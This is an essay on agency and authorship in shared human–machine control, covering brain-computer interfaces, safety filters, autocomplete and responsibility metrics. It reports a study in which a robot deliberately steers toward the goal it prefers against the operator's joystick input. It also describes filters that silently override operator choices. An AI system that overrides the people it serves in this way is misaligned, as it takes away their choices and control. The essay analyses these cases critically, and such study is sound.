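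Some philosophers do count such software as an agent. The causal theory requires an agent to have intentions, which several philosophers believe AI systems can form. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a system be autonomous, interactive and adaptive. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) discusses brain implants that read neural activity and use a learning algorithm to determine how to stimulate the brain. Tesink and colleagues assume a minimal definition of this kind, which they acknowledge is contested.

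A filter with a fixed threshold does not meet the minimal definition of an agent because it does not adapt. A robot arm that revises its estimate of the operator's goal and plans its own route might meet it. But Peacocke's ban concerns intentions, which the minimal definition leaves out, so a robot could be a minimal agent without falling under the ban. If the robot's planned movement did count as an intention, the ban would exclude too much. The operator would lose authorship of every blended movement, even if the robot contributed 5 per cent or computed the same command she gave.

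Tesink and colleagues doubt that an implant and its user can act together as two people do when they carry a table. That would take a shared intention, which seems to require each to be aware of what the other intends, and the user can't follow the implant's computations. The same difficulty arises for an operator whose robot silently corrects her. Tesink and colleagues also consider the view that the device becomes part of the user, so that its effects are hers in the way that a memory that comes to mind unprompted is. That is more plausible for an implant that helps produce many of a person's thoughts than for a motor in a steering column.

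Buckareff argues that a corrector without intentions of its own can still carry out those of its designers. He imagines a fail-safe device that executes a person's intentions only when they agree with its designer's, and holds that its intervention undermines the person's agency just as a human intervener's would, because it acts as the designer's proxy. A forbidden zone in a surgical robot works much like this device, since it lets the surgeon's commands through until they cross a boundary. The intention that stops the instrument is the manufacturer's if the manufacturer set the boundary, or the surgeon's own earlier intention if she set it before the operation.

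The proxy argument needs limits, because ordinary tools also embody their designers' intentions. A kettle switches itself off because an engineer wanted it to, but the person who fills it still makes the tea. Buckareff distinguishes helping someone carry out an intention from guaranteeing a result that someone else wants. This gives the right answer for the kettle, which helps a person make the tea they intended to make, but many commercial systems do some of each.

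The argument is also weaker for systems that learn. Tesink and colleagues explain that designers lose control over a self-learning algorithm with every new input, so it becomes less plausible to attribute what it does to them. When a generative model trained on recordings alters an operator's command, its designers probably had no intention about that movement. If the model has no intentions either, no one else has a competing claim to authorship. The operator's own claim still depends on whether the movement responds to her intention and whether she can change it.

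### A corrector that never steps in

In many shared-control systems, the corrector runs all the time but rarely changes anything. A 1969 example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt closely fits this situation. A man named Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action, and is ready to intervene if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do it, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt concluded that he is fully responsible because Black played no part in what he did.

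Suppose a surgeon works for an hour near a forbidden zone and never touches its boundary. She could not have pushed the instrument into the zone, but this limit played no part in producing her movements, so on Frankfurt's reasoning they are entirely hers. Buckareff describes a family of theories of free will based on the same idea, that what matters is the process that actually produced the decision, not the alternatives the person had.

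In the example, Jones doesn't know about Black, but a surgeon who knows about the boundary may work faster or closer to the retina because of it. The boundary then affects her movements even if it never blocks one.

The other difference is that a machine that blends its commands with the operator's contributes even when the two commands happen to be the same. If its share of control is 0.3, it supplies 30 per cent of the blend, although the executed action is identical to the operator's command, just as it would be with an idle safety filter. A record of only the operator's command and the executed action isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

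### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces come close to making Peacocke's story real, with a computer in place of the neurophysiologist. Sensors record activity in the user's brain, a program called a decoder translates it into a command, and a cursor, wheelchair or robot arm carries the command out. With a joystick, one can usually compare what the hand did with what the machine did, but the user of a brain-computer interface need not move at all, so there is no hand movement to compare.

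*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) sorts brain-computer interfaces by what the user has to do. With an active interface, the user performs a mental task, such as imagining a movement of the right hand. With a reactive interface, the user concentrates on one of several flashing letters, and the device detects a brain signal that occurs about 300 milliseconds after the chosen letter flashes. A passive interface only monitors states such as attention or frustration.

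Steinert and colleagues conclude that, under the causal theory, users of active and reactive interfaces are acting, because they intend the result and perform a mental act to bring it about. Events that a passive interface triggers are not actions. Even with an active interface, moving the arm is no longer a basic action, because the user moves it by imagining something.

Steinert and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of control: starting a movement, guiding it and stopping it. Some interfaces take a goal, such as "get the cup", and leave the details to the robot, so the user starts the movement but does not guide it. Others take a series of small commands, such as repeated turns to the right, which let the user do both. They propose that either starting or guiding can be enough for action if the other conditions hold. By that standard, an operator who picks a goal and lets a robot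 arm do all the reaching can still be acting.

Engineers also want interfaces that predict what the user is about to do and begin without a command. These would be less tiring to use, but they could leave the user able only to stop a movement. Steinert and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the movement the user's own action. They compare such movements to the gestures people make in conversation without noticing. People could control these gestures by paying attention to them, but Steinert and colleagues don't think that makes the gestures actions.

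Frankfurt's later example, from 1978, suggests a more generous answer. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, yet the car is still under the driver's guidance. The two verdicts are compatible if the difference is attention, because the driver is watching the road and the person gesturing is not watching their hands. The user's power to stop the machine would then support the user's authorship only when the user can tell what the machine is doing in time to stop it.

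Active interfaces raise their own difficulty because a user can imagine a movement without deciding to make it. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, compare two men who each punch someone during an argument and then deny having meant to. Sam used his own arm, and his denial is hard to believe. Bob used a robotic arm that he controls by vividly imagining movements. He may have pictured the punch without deciding to throw it, or the decoder may have mistaken one brain signal for another.

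Researchers do not know what in the brain marks the point when a plan becomes an attempt, so Rainey and colleagues expect users' control to be limited however skilled they become. They also suggest that Bob's own act may be to trigger the device, and that the arm's movement may be more like what happens when someone tries to catch a ball with a net.

Mehta argues that some of these movements are voluntary but unintentional. Her main example is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, who plays computer chess by imagining the cursor moving. Suppose a player imagines two moves while choosing between them, and the decoder carries out the rejected one. The player deliberately used the device and imagined the move, but never intended to make it. This is less likely with a joystick, because a person can think about pushing it without pushing it.

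*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) goes further, arguing that behaviour produced through current interfaces fails the conditions for intentional physical action on both causal and non-causal theories. It starts from the view that physical actions are bodily movements causally related to a person's intentions. Steinert and colleagues reject that starting point. In their view, the causal theory defines an action by its causes, so it doesn't require the body to move.

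By contrast, Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that these interfaces raise no special problem, at least for judging moral culpability, and should be treated like ordinary, though complex, tools. In his view, judging whether a user is culpable does not require first finding out whether the device decoded the user's intentions correctly. Rainey and colleagues come fairly close to this position, treating most action through an interface as conventional action, perhaps as complicated tool use, with some allowance for the user's limited control. Steinert and colleagues object that an interface is not just another tool, because people direct ordinary tools by moving their bodies.

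The tool comparison is more convincing about culpability than about authorship. According to *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the literature, some ethicists compare the user's responsibility to a driver's and others to a dog-owner's. An owner may be responsible for a bite even though biting was the dog's action. Likewise, Bob might be culpable for using a risky arm in a heated argument even if the punch was not his intentional action.

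Steinert and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to a joystick-controlled robot, because the operator directs it by hand. But the robot still differs from a simple tool, because its software may act on an estimate of what the operator wants. A carpenter can miss a nail with a hammer, but a robot can also go to the wrong object because its software misidentified the one the operator meant.

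## When correction becomes substitution

A robot that fetches the bottle when its operator wanted the cup has done more than clean up her command. In a substitution, the executed action no longer carries out the operator's intent but some other aim or choice, whereas a correction still serves that intent. To tell them apart, one could ask how large the change was, whether the operator's goal survived it, whether a different command would have led to a different result, whether the operator could have overridden the change, or whether she would endorse it on learning of it. These tests often disagree, as four cases illustrate:

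- A tremor filter removes the shake from a surgeon's slow movement toward a blood vessel.
- A driver swerves around a ladder lying in the road. The lane-keeper resists because the car is leaving its lane, and the car clips the ladder.
- An operator steers a robot arm toward the left of two cups, which is hers. The assistant has already settled on the right-hand cup, which people usually take, and goes there whatever she does.
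- A programmer types the first line of a function to add up a customer's orders. An autocomplete tool suggests the other 30 lines, and the programmer accepts them after a glance. The code leaves out cancelled orders, a question the programmer hadn't thought about.

### The size of the change

When a robot follows a joystick, engineers can measure a change of direction exactly. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, define the disagreement angle as the angle between the operator's command and the executed action:

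θ = arctan2(|executed × command|, executed · command)

After a study with 24 people, Collier and colleagues suggested that a robot could monitor the angle between its operator's command and its own motion as a rough guide to whether the operator still feels in control. The cross product of the two vectors is proportional to the sine of this angle and the dot product to its cosine, so the arctan2 function can calculate the angle, between 0° and 180°, from the two products. If the command is straight ahead, (1, 0), and the robot moves along (0.94, 0.34), the cross product is 0.34, the dot product is 0.94 and the angle is 20°. A linear blend with α = 0.5 produces this angle when the machine's command points 40° to one side.

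The angle ignores speed, which matters little for their robot because its speed normally comes from the joystick. On a machine whose software can also slow it down, the angle between a command to go fast and a crawl in the same direction is 0°. If the software stops the robot completely, the angle is undefined, but many programming languages return 0, so a log would record a complete veto as perfect agreement. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) use a measure that also picks up changes of speed, the length of the difference between the command and the executed action, ‖command − executed‖.

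A single number for how much the AI changed an input can fail to show which part of the input changed. Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, describe an operator who is still adjusting the position of a robot hand and has not yet begun to turn it. Under the usual rule, α, the robot's share of control, rises toward 1 as the hand nears the object, so the robot takes over the rotation as well and may grasp from above when the operator wanted to grasp from the side. Because the operator and robot agree about position, a measure based on position alone would miss their disagreement about rotation. Bowman and Zhang give each of the six dimensions of movement its own α.

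Even a perfect measure of a correction's size would sort the cases badly. Suppose the surgeon's hand moves forward at 1 millimetre per second while tremor carries it sideways at 5. Removing the sideways motion changes the direction by 79°, but the instrument now goes where the surgeon wants it. Suppose the driver's swerve would have turned the car 5° and the lane-keeper cuts that to 4°. After 20 metres the car has moved 1.40 metres sideways instead of 1.75, which can be enough to hit the ladder. No threshold on size can classify both cases correctly, because the larger correction serves the operator's goal and the smaller one defeats it.

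The two cups may also stand only a few degrees apart. An angle makes no sense for the function, which is text, and the number of added lines doesn't indicate whether they are the right ones.

### Whether the goal survives

Asking about the goal gives plausible answers for the surgeon, the driver and the woman who wanted her own cup. It is also close to the definition of substitution, so the main difficulty is determining what the goal was. People have goals at several levels. One user fed by Javdani and colleagues' robot complained that the fully automatic version "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The robot met the user's goal of eating a marshmallow but not the goal of eating that particular one.

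*Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation* (2023) turns the test into a design rule. The robot may depart from the operator's movements only as far as the task tolerates, so that its adjustments do not affect whether the task gets done. A robot carrying a round cup of water, for instance, could turn the cup about its vertical axis without spilling any. But someone still has to specify the tolerances, and they may leave out one of the operator's goals, such as having the picture on the cup face her guest.

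The programmer wanted a total and got one, but she had no view on cancelled orders, so her goal does not settle whether this was correction or substitution. The tool made a decision that she had left open without noticing, so it neither corrected a mistake nor replaced a choice she had made.

A goal can also survive by luck, as it would if the operator happened to want the right-hand cup.

### Other commands and overrides

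To rule out luck, one can ask whether a different command from the operator would have changed the result. In the causal theory of action, a similar question applies to intentions, but commands are more practical to use because a machine can record them. The assistant that picks the target fails this test, as does the robot that brought the cup whatever its operator asked for.

The test is too lenient toward the lane-keeper, since a harder turn of the wheel would have cleared the ladder. The guard that ignored a startled driver's jerk of the wheel did what the driver intended, so the test is too strict there. Its result also depends on which other commands one considers. For example, the tremor filter would remove a surgeon's deliberate flick of the instrument along with the shake. Entropy-based measures from information theory give a degree instead of a yes-or-no answer.

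Override is a narrower power, because it requires only that some available command would have cancelled the change. Both the driver and the programmer had it, since the programmer could have pressed another key. Neither used it, because the driver had no time to find out how hard to turn and the programmer did not notice anything to reject. A power to stop the machine counts for little when its user can't tell in time what it is doing, as with brain-computer interfaces that act without a command. Some overrides also cancel too much. Oh and colleagues mention drivers who switch off lane-keeping altogether because it bounces the car between lane markings, and who therefore lose the corrections they would have wanted.

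The surgeon, by contrast, usually can't override the tremor filter in the middle of a movement. Tremor filtering is still one of the least troubling corrections in use, so the lack of an override isn't enough to make a correction a substitution.

### Whether the operator would endorse it

Surgeons endorse tremor filtering in advance by operating with it switched on. The driver who hit the ladder would presumably object to the lane-keeper's resistance, but might have been grateful for it if the "ladder" had been a shadow and a lorry had been passing in the next lane. Judgments made afterwards depend on the outcome. The paper on task tolerances cites an experiment in which users put up with losing control only in return for a significant improvement in performance.

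Endorsing a result is also different from choosing it. A diner may be delighted with a dish the waiter brought by mistake, but she still didn't order it. Likewise, the operator might decide that the right-hand cup was nicer, but the assistant would still have chosen it.

Endorsing corrections in advance avoids the problem of hindsight. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a system that communicates through forces the operator feels in the controls. Designers usually fix in advance how such a system intervenes, but this one learns it from a few demonstrations by the user and adjusts its safety settings to match. Someone who has shown the machine how to resist has less reason to complain when it does. Even so, the user has consented to a kind of intervention, not to every instance of it, and the driver may have chosen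 strong lane-keeping without thinking of ladders.

Applied to the four cases, the tests give these verdicts:

| Test | Tremor filter | Lane-keeper | Target picker | Autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Substitution | Correction | Correction | Substitution |
| Goal survives | Correction | Substitution | Substitution | Open |
| Other command, other result | Correction | Correction | Substitution | Correction |
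| Could override | Substitution | Correction | Substitution | Correction |
| Would endorse | Correction | Substitution | Substitution | Depends on her view of cancelled orders |

The goal survival and endorsement tests agree whenever both give a definite answer. Goal survival seems the better primary test because the operator's goal at the time is fixed, while endorsement can change afterward. It has to be paired with the test of other commands, which detects goals that survive only by luck. Size and override are easier to measure but are useful mainly as warning signs.

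### The smallest safe change

Many engineers try to respect the operator by changing her command as little as possible. A safety filter is software that alters only commands that would lead to danger, and only enough to prevent it. It requires every executed action to be safe. Some other methods only add a penalty for coming close to obstacles, which discourages unsafe movements without ruling them out, as Guler and colleagues explain.

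Oh and colleagues built such a filter for a racing simulator. Many times a second, it solves this problem:

executed = the action u that minimises ‖u − command‖², subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

Here x is the current situation, and an action combines steering, throttle and brake. The safety margin at any moment is the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever is smaller. V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the car is driven as safely as possible, and Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the car first takes action u. As long as V is at or above zero, an accident can still be avoided. The number γ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the margin a single action may use up. If V is 2 metres and γ is 0.7, the filter accepts any action that keeps Q at 1.4 metres or more. If the driver's own action meets that condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

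This kind of condition is called a control barrier function constraint. An older design, the last-resort filter, doesn't change the driver's commands until V reaches zero, then replaces the whole command with the safest available action. It gives the driver more freedom for longer, but the takeover is abrupt and ignores what the driver is doing.

The smallest correction can still replace an operator's choice, most clearly when there are two ways around an obstacle. Suppose an operator heads 1° to the left of a post's centre, and the nearest safe headings are 15° to either side. Going left requires a change of 14° and going right a change of 16°, so a filter that minimises the change steers left. If she was about to turn right, the filter has overridden her choice because of a 2° difference. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey,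 Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) makes this selection explicit. Its optimisation includes on-off variables that determine which side of the obstacle the robot must stay on, and the solver sets them together with the movement.

Chaubey and colleagues point out that this leaves users free to switch sides. The filter solves the problem again at each step, so an operator who steers right early enough will go right. That freedom shrinks as the robot passes the post. In a simulated task with 66 participants, their filter reduced workload and improved trust, perceived control and performance, so people evidently don't experience such filters as a constant struggle. These averages don't show how often the filter picked a side the participant would have rejected.

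The designer also decides which change counts as smallest. Chaubey and colleagues' formula includes weights that make some changes count for more than others. Suppose a driver is closing on a slower car, and the filter can either brake by 0.5 or steer around it by 0.4. With equal weights, the squared changes are 0.25 for braking and 0.16 for steering, so the filter steers and the driver overtakes. If the designer doubles the weight on steering, its figure rises to 0.32, so the filter brakes and the driver stays behind the slower car.

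A filter's definition of safety can remove choices before any optimisation begins. A filter that guarded against a hostile driver would have made overtaking impossible, because such a driver could always swerve into a car alongside. Oh and colleagues therefore trained their filter without assuming that the other driver would be hostile, and accepted weaker protection against collisions so that people could race.

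A series of minimal changes can also stop an operator from reaching her goal. If she pushes a robot straight at a flat wall, the smallest safe change cancels the whole movement, and the robot stays at the wall for as long as she keeps pushing. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proved that something similar can happen with automatic controllers that combine a goal with a safety constraint. The system can settle at the edge of the unsafe region and never reach its goal, even with a single obstacle of a simple shape. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) extends the analysis to systems that drift away without limit or repeat the same loop. Unlike a fixed controller, a human operator can notice that she is stuck and try another direction, but she has to work out that the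 filter is the reason.

### Small corrections at the racetrack

Oh and colleagues tested their filter with 83 people, who drove a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit with a real steering wheel and pedals. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the new filter (29 people), a last-resort filter (29), or no filter (25), then for five more minutes without help. The researchers told all of them only that they might receive assistance, which helped control for the effect of believing they were being helped. Whenever either filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change.

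The new filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 per cent of the time compared with 19.7 per cent) but made smaller changes, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on controls that each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the new filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and slightly but not significantly less in control than drivers with no filter. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups and had almost no accidents. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but the difference in collisions was not significant.

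The experiment is good evidence that people mind frequent small changes less than rare large ones, but weaker evidence about whose choices the car carried out. Oh and colleagues define agency as the driver's degree of control over the vehicle and measure it partly by the size of the changes, so their filter scores well on a quantity it minimises. The arrows also mean that the corrections were not silent.

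The "minimal" correction can be larger than the formula suggests, because the software tries only 2,000 points on the straight line between the driver's action and the safest known action. It takes the safe point nearest to the driver's action. Searching more widely had given poor results because the learned estimate of safety contains errors. Suppose the safest action is to brake hard and steer left, but a little braking alone would be enough. Every point on the line that adds braking also adds some steering to the left, so the driver gets part of the software's safest manoeuvre along with the correction she needed.

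Oh and colleagues also set the filter's timing by their own preference, choosing γ = 0.7 after trying out values themselves. In tests with a software driver, higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more, and 0.7 scored best on a weighted combination of smoothness and fidelity to those commands.

### A robot that steers its operator

Safety filters accept the operator's goal as long as it is safe. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that tries to change the operator's goal. They dispute the common assumption that users are always right about their goals, since someone may choose an unstable grip or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Their robot starts moving toward the goal it rates as better and monitors the operator's reaction. It continues if she goes along, but switches to her goal if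 she keeps pushing the other way, to avoid losing her trust.

The robot estimates the operator's goal and her adaptability, the probability that she will switch to the robot's goal once she recognises it. Each step of open disagreement carries a penalty. In the experiment, reaching the better goal earned 11 points, reaching the other earned 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted up to 0.32. Full disagreement subtracts 0.96 points over three steps and 1.28 over four, while the better goal is worth only one point more, so insisting is worthwhile only if the operator is likely to switch within about three steps. Without the penalty the robot would never give in, because the joystick does not move the arm directly and is only an input the software uses to infer what the person wants.

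Fifty-one people used the arm to clear two bottles from a table, three times each. They said which bottle they wanted to remove first, and the experimenters then made the other one the "better" goal. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's bottle on the last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. When the robot followed its user, 15 of 17 kept to their own choice throughout. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5. That was not significantly lower than trust in the robot that followed its user, and it was higher than trust in a robot that always went to its own bottle.

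With about 16 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference in trust does not show that people trusted the two robots equally. Some of the distrust of the robot that always insisted may also have come from surprise. The experimenters told users of the adaptive and obedient robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but the paper reports no such warning for users of the robot that always insisted.

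This robot's intervention becomes substitution when it changes the operator's goal rather than her means of reaching it. If she wants to lift a bottle and picks a grip that will drop it, moving her to a better grip is a correction, even if she resists at first, because it serves her goal. In the experiment, though, the choice of bottle was the goal, as far as participants had been told. While the arm moved toward the other bottle against the joystick, it was substituting the experimenters' preference for the participant's, although perhaps for only a few steps. Once a participant decided to go along, the rest of the movement did carry out her intent, but the robot had brought about that intent.

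The participants could have overridden the robot by persisting, but persistence did not always work in simulations. With simulated users who never gave in, the robot sometimes recognised their stubbornness only when it was already close to its own goal, and then it carried on. A person's later willingness to go along might count as endorsement, but the bottles stood symmetrically and the robot offered no reason to prefer one. People who switched learned where the robot was going but not why that was better. A passenger who agrees to another route after hearing about a traffic jam has a reason to judge, unlike someone who gives up because the wheel keeps turning the other way.

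*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a robot that varies how it responds to the operator's input so that she can feel where it plans to go. In user studies, this improved performance and agreement between person and robot. But the robot's responses also guide the operator's actions, so agreement may have risen partly because people gave way to the robot.

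### Leaving the choices to the operator

Designers can try to separate the parts of a task that involve a choice from those that don't, instead of judging each change afterwards. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) have the software work out the best movement toward every possible goal. The software can help without knowing the goal where these movements point the same way. Where they diverge, as between two cups or in front of an obstacle, the robot has reached a decision point and control shifts to the human. Training penalises the software for departing from the human's command at decision points and from the best movement toward the true goal elsewhere. The method beat direct control in tests, although the operators were simulated. It would also have left the choice of cup to the operator. Like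 other methods that start from a list of goals, it can't recognise a decision involving a goal that isn't on the list.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to code. It describes suggestions that begin helpfully but then build in a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix after accepting a large block. The paper's assistant learns to complete text only while it is predictable. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of code that a human wrote, and the software multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23, so the suggestion ends after the third piece and leaves the fourth as the programmer's decision.

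In a study of 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a conventional one. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the accepted characters. Shorter suggestions are easier to check, which may explain part of the improvement.

Predictability is an imperfect sign that the programmer has nothing to decide. If an assistant ends its suggestion when the combined probability falls below 0.5, seven pieces of routine code with a probability of 0.9 each are enough to end it, even though the programmer has no real choice to make there. The opposite error, continuing past a real choice, matters more for authorship. If most programmers leave cancelled orders out of a total, the line that excludes them is highly predictable, and the assistant will write it even for a programmer who needs them included.

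## Measuring how much of an outcome the human determined

An engineer comparing two designs or an investigator after a crash may want to know how much of the result came from the person. Classifying a change as correction or substitution doesn't measure this. Neither does the arbitration weight α or the disagreement angle, since both describe the command and the movement but not what the movement led to. Researchers have therefore proposed measures of causal responsibility, meaning how much a party's actions contributed to an outcome. Causal responsibility is narrower than blame or liability, though both often depend on it.

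### The uncertainty the machine leaves

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures the human's share by how unpredictable the outcome remains to someone who already knows the machine's part in it. It expresses this uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain event.

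human share = H(outcome | machine) / H(outcome)

H(outcome) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. H(outcome | machine) is the uncertainty that remains after we know what the machine sensed, inferred and proposed. The share is 0 if the machine's state fully determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine.

Suppose a machine recommends accepting or rejecting each part on a production line, a worker makes the final decision, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the worker's decision matches the recommendation 90 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

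−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the human share is about 0.47. It is that high for a worker who overrules the machine only one time in ten because nobody can tell from the machine's state when it will happen. For a worker who overrules it one time in a hundred, the share is 0.08.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to an imagined weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. They assumed that the operator makes the best use of the machine's classification. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share drops below 20 per cent. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only call it off, provided time pressure plays no role. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading.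 If the machine's designers weigh the consequences of errors very differently from the operator, the operator has good reason to overrule it, and the human share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent even when the machine is far superior.

The formula is harder to apply to silent correction because the machine's state often depends on the operator's command. With a surgeon's tremor filter, for example, the same hand and instrument movements can give the surgeon a share of 0 or 1, depending on how an analyst classifies the filtering. The share is 0 if the analyst treats the filtered command as the machine's chosen action, because that action determines where the instrument goes. It is 1 if the analyst treats the filter as part of carrying out the surgeon's action.

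### The share people took and the share they felt

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the formula's predictions with people's behaviour. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. The two kinds of rectangle were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the other half. Each student judged 100 items with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one.

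| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two accurate systems. One was so cautious that it flagged 65 per cent of the intact items as defective. With the cautious system, the formula predicted a human share of 73 per cent, and the students' share was 85 per cent. With the other system, it predicted 12 per cent, and their share was 43 per cent.

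Across the six conditions, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This shows that they rise and fall together, but they can still differ widely, as they did both times weak inspectors had a good system. These students overestimated their own ability. They would have done better to follow the light and ignore the rectangle, so their larger share of the decisions led to worse ones.

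How responsible students felt also followed their measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But the feeling seems to have come mainly from how good they thought the system was, and less from what they had contributed. The three questions used for this score asked whether students had used the system, relied on it and needed it, so the score is closer to a measure of reliance than of responsibility. A separate question asked whether a person with such a system "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak inspectors with the accurate system answered 4.3 out of 7 on average, even though the human share calculated for that condition was 12 per cent.

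### What a high share can mean

Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time about two equally likely answers, and the operator has the final decision. The formula gives these shares to six different operators:

| What the operator does | Matches the machine | Is right | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every proposal | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Corrects every machine error and changes nothing else | 90% | 100% | 0.47 |
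| Reverses one proposal in ten at random | 90% | 82% | 0.47 |
| Ignores the machine and is right 90% of the time | 82% | 90% | 0.68 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Reverses every proposal | 0% | 10% | 0 |

The coin-tosser gets the highest possible share for contributing only noise. The formula also can't distinguish an expert who catches every error from someone who meddles at random. It assigns all the leftover uncertainty to the human because the model assumes the system has no noise. A loose cable that sometimes flipped the result would therefore raise the human share too.

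The operator who ignores the machine makes every decision alone but gets a share of only 0.68, because the formula counts only what is unique to the human, and two good judges of the same facts usually agree. For the robot that brings the cup whatever its operator asks for, the human's share is undefined, because the outcome never varies and the formula divides zero by zero.

Douer and Meyer intend the measure for comparing designs and state that it does not assess a person's responsibility for a single past event. It averages over many occasions and assumes that the person and the machine behave in a stable way. Operators who are still adapting to the assistance violate this assumption.

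### How close an act came to deciding the outcome

An investigator usually has a single event to explain. The simplest test of whether an act caused it is whether it would have happened without the act, but this test fails when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote was necessary for the win, so by this test nobody's vote caused it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count an act as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change to the other circumstances. Its degree of responsibility is

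1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to bring the count to 6–5. The remaining vote would then decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the actual count was 6–5, no other change is necessary, and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

Suppose a driver and an automatic braking system brake at the same moment for a child in the road, and either alone would have stopped the car in time. The driver's braking would be decisive after one change, removing the system's braking, so the driver's degree of responsibility for the stop is 1/2, and so is the system's. If the road is wet and the car stops in time only because both braked, each has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern suggest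 that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Timing changes the result. Suppose the driver brakes first and the system, detecting that the car is already slowing, never applies the brakes. The system's degree is then 0 because it did not cause the stop, although it would have stopped the car a moment later. The driver's degree is 1 if the analyst may consider a situation in which neither the driver nor the system brakes, even though the system is switched on. If the analyst excludes that situation as unrealistic, the system has to be switched off first, which counts as one change and makes the driver's degree 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that takes into account which situations are normal. For a braking system that almost never fails, this refinement would presumably favour 1/2.

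The formula also ignores how much each party contributed, so Chockler and Halpern propose adding weights. If the driver's braking has a weight of 3 and the system's has a weight of 1, the degrees in the simultaneous case become 0.75 and 0.25, but someone has to justify the weights. Even the unweighted measure has some support from psychology. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that it predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than two simpler models, one of which only checked whether the act made a difference.

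### Options that one party takes from another

A third approach looks at the choices a party had left. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, developed it for traffic, where road users affect each other by getting in the way. They count a move as feasible if it doesn't lead to a collision, and compare what one agent did with the move that norms would lead people to expect of it:

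reduction = (options after the expected move − options after the actual move) / options after the expected move

In their example, two agents stand in a lane and the expected move for both is to stay put. If the first agent stays, the second has six feasible moves. The first instead steps toward the second, leaving it five, so the first agent's score is 1/6, or 0.17. The second steps toward the first and cuts its moves from four to three, so the second agent's score is 1/4, or 0.25. Each step removes one move, but the second agent scores higher because the first had fewer moves to begin with.

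The scores depend heavily on which move is expected. If the norm is to drive two steps forward, the second agent could expect to have only four feasible moves. The first agent's single step leaves it five, so the score changes from 0.17 to −0.25, a score George and colleagues call courteous. For a lane-keeping system, the expected move might be to do nothing or to correct the car as the manual describes. If the expected move is to correct the car, every ordinary correction scores 0 by definition.

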